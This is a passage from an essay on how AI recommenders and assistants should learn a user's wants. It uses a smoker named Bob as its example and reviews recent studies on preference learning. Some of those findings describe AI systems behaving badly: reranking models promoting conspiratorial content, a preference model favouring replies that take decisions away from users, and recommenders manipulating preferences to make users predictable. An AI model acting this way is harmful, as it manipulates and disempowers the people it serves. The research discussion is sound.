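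Enjoyment and clicking both favoured the scandal, but approval did not. Wanting and liking matched in this experiment, although addiction is supposed to separate them. An AI that learned from pleasure would have made the same recommendations as one that learned from clicks, at least for many readers.

The experiment also qualifies the claim in *Recommended Selves* that behaviour cannot reveal what people want to want. Khambatta and colleagues predicted new users' ideals from their responses to articles, without asking them, but could do so only because 898 other people had stated theirs directly. A similar system could use other smokers' answers to estimate how likely Bob is to want to stop. That estimate would be a reasonable starting point but a poor substitute for his own answer.

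If the three groups were the same size, the actual and ideal predictions were different articles for about 58% of the people who received one or the other. An AI that asked its user about every such conflict would therefore ask more than half the time.

### Recent results from recommenders and assistants

A recommender can undo a designer's good intentions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of a platform's campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people clicked on, the recommender learned from those clicks, and people ended up more engaged with the platform long after the campaign ended. An assistant that showed Bob material about quitting could make a similar error by treating his interest in it as a taste for content about cigarettes.

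*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested language models that reorder political content according to written instructions. When told only to personalise, the models chose more relevant items but narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three also promoted extreme or conspiratorial content to users whose histories contained it. Adding a short constraint greatly reduced this on all three models, and the results were still more relevant than the platform's own ranking. A designer can therefore say in one sentence what the system should not learn from a user's past. For Bob, the sentence might be "do not treat past smoking as a reason to suggest cigarettes", but whether that is right depends on whether he values cigarettes.

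Conversational assistants raise a further difficulty because they learn partly from which replies people prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict these preferences, then train the assistant to score well on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested such a model on 3,600 invented conversations in which a reply could take a decision away from the user, for instance by settling a question about values that should perhaps be left to them. The researchers generated several replies at a time and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The model sometimes favoured a disempowering reply over an available alternative, but it had no strong general tendency to do so. The paper warns that if people's ratings reflect momentary satisfaction, standard training may not be enough to reduce such replies.

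*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines how people rely on language models for subjective questions about their own lives. In one part of the research, 200 people compared ordinary replies with replies from a retrained model, with either short-term or long-term goals in mind. The paper concludes that current models suit people's immediate preferences but may not suit long-term goals such as self-discovery and independent reasoning. The task took ten minutes, so it measured only what people thought would serve them in the long term.

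These results matter for any plan to have an AI learn from people's reflection. If Bob asks his assistant whether he should give up smoking, he may prefer a firm answer, and an assistant trained on his preference will give him one. When it later asks Bob what he thinks, he may repeat the opinion it gave him.

### Wants that people do not endorse

One objection to any proposal that sets some wants aside is that those wants are still the person's own. Bob craves a cigarette whether or not he approves of the craving, and resisting it is hard for him. Babies and animals have no opinion about whether their wants are good, yet most people think it matters whether those wants are met. A want can therefore matter without being endorsed.

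The calm self doesn't automatically have authority either. In Pennesi's model, an observer who varied the strength of a cue could infer from a person's choices what the hot self and the calm, or cold, self each prefer, but not which one to serve. The cold self can be seriously wrong. A man brought up to believe that homosexuality is a sin may fall in love with another man and be happy with him, yet sincerely wish in his calmer moments that he felt otherwise. An assistant that learned only from his stated approval would help him end the relationship.

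Some people also value their drug use without being mistaken. An 85-year-old woman who knows the risks may regard the cigarette she shares with her sister as the best part of her day. If an assistant treated her smoking as a symptom because most smokers want to quit, it would replace her values with those of most smokers.

One reply is that an assistant can take a want into account without promoting it. Bob's assistant could leave him free to buy cigarettes, and could fetch them when he asked, without offering them or arranging his day around them. This respects his liberty, but it still gives less weight to a want he doesn't endorse, and a defender of that want could fairly ask why.

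Reflection gives a better answer for the man in love, because he might give up the belief behind his disapproval if he examined it, as many people in his position have. An addicted person's wish to stop often survives reflection, because it rests on accurate beliefs about health, money and family. The difference is a matter of degree, since some people reflect for years and still keep a belief that makes them miserable.

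Other work considers where a want came from. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that recommenders often change people's preferences by trying to learn them, and can improve their predictions by making users more predictable. It proposes that a system should learn which changes in their preferences people would welcome. This is a strong reason not to count a craving that the AI created. The approach works less well for Bob, because repeated exposure also produces tastes that people are glad to have, such as a liking for coffee.

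### A good assistant instead of a satisfied preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption behind most of this debate that an assistant's job is to satisfy the right preferences once someone has identified them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change with context. If Bob's preferences on Monday morning conflict with those on Friday night, it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI with them. The arbitrary scores for liking, wanting and approving suggest that it may also be impossible to put all his values on one scale.

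One proposal is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, according to standards that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed. For smokers, such standards might require it to make any legal purchase an adult asks for, be honest about the risks, never tempt someone who has said he is quitting, and help promptly when he asks. An assistant could follow most of these rules without knowing whether a smoker such as Bob values smoking. It would also have an answer to the objection from unendorsed wants, because its reason for not promoting cigarettes would be its role and not a judgment that one of Bob's wants is less truly his.

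The difficulty is then agreeing on the standards. A shop assistant sells cigarettes without comment while a doctor brings up smoking at every visit, and people will disagree about which a household AI should resemble. Those affected include smokers who want to be left alone, smokers who want to be stopped, their families and the companies that sell the cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and they do not claim that agreement will be easy.

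Some of the standards also require the knowledge they were supposed to make unnecessary. An assistant can follow the rule "help Bob when he asks" by listening. But if the rule is to help people who would want help and have not asked, the assistant has to work out whether Bob is one of them.
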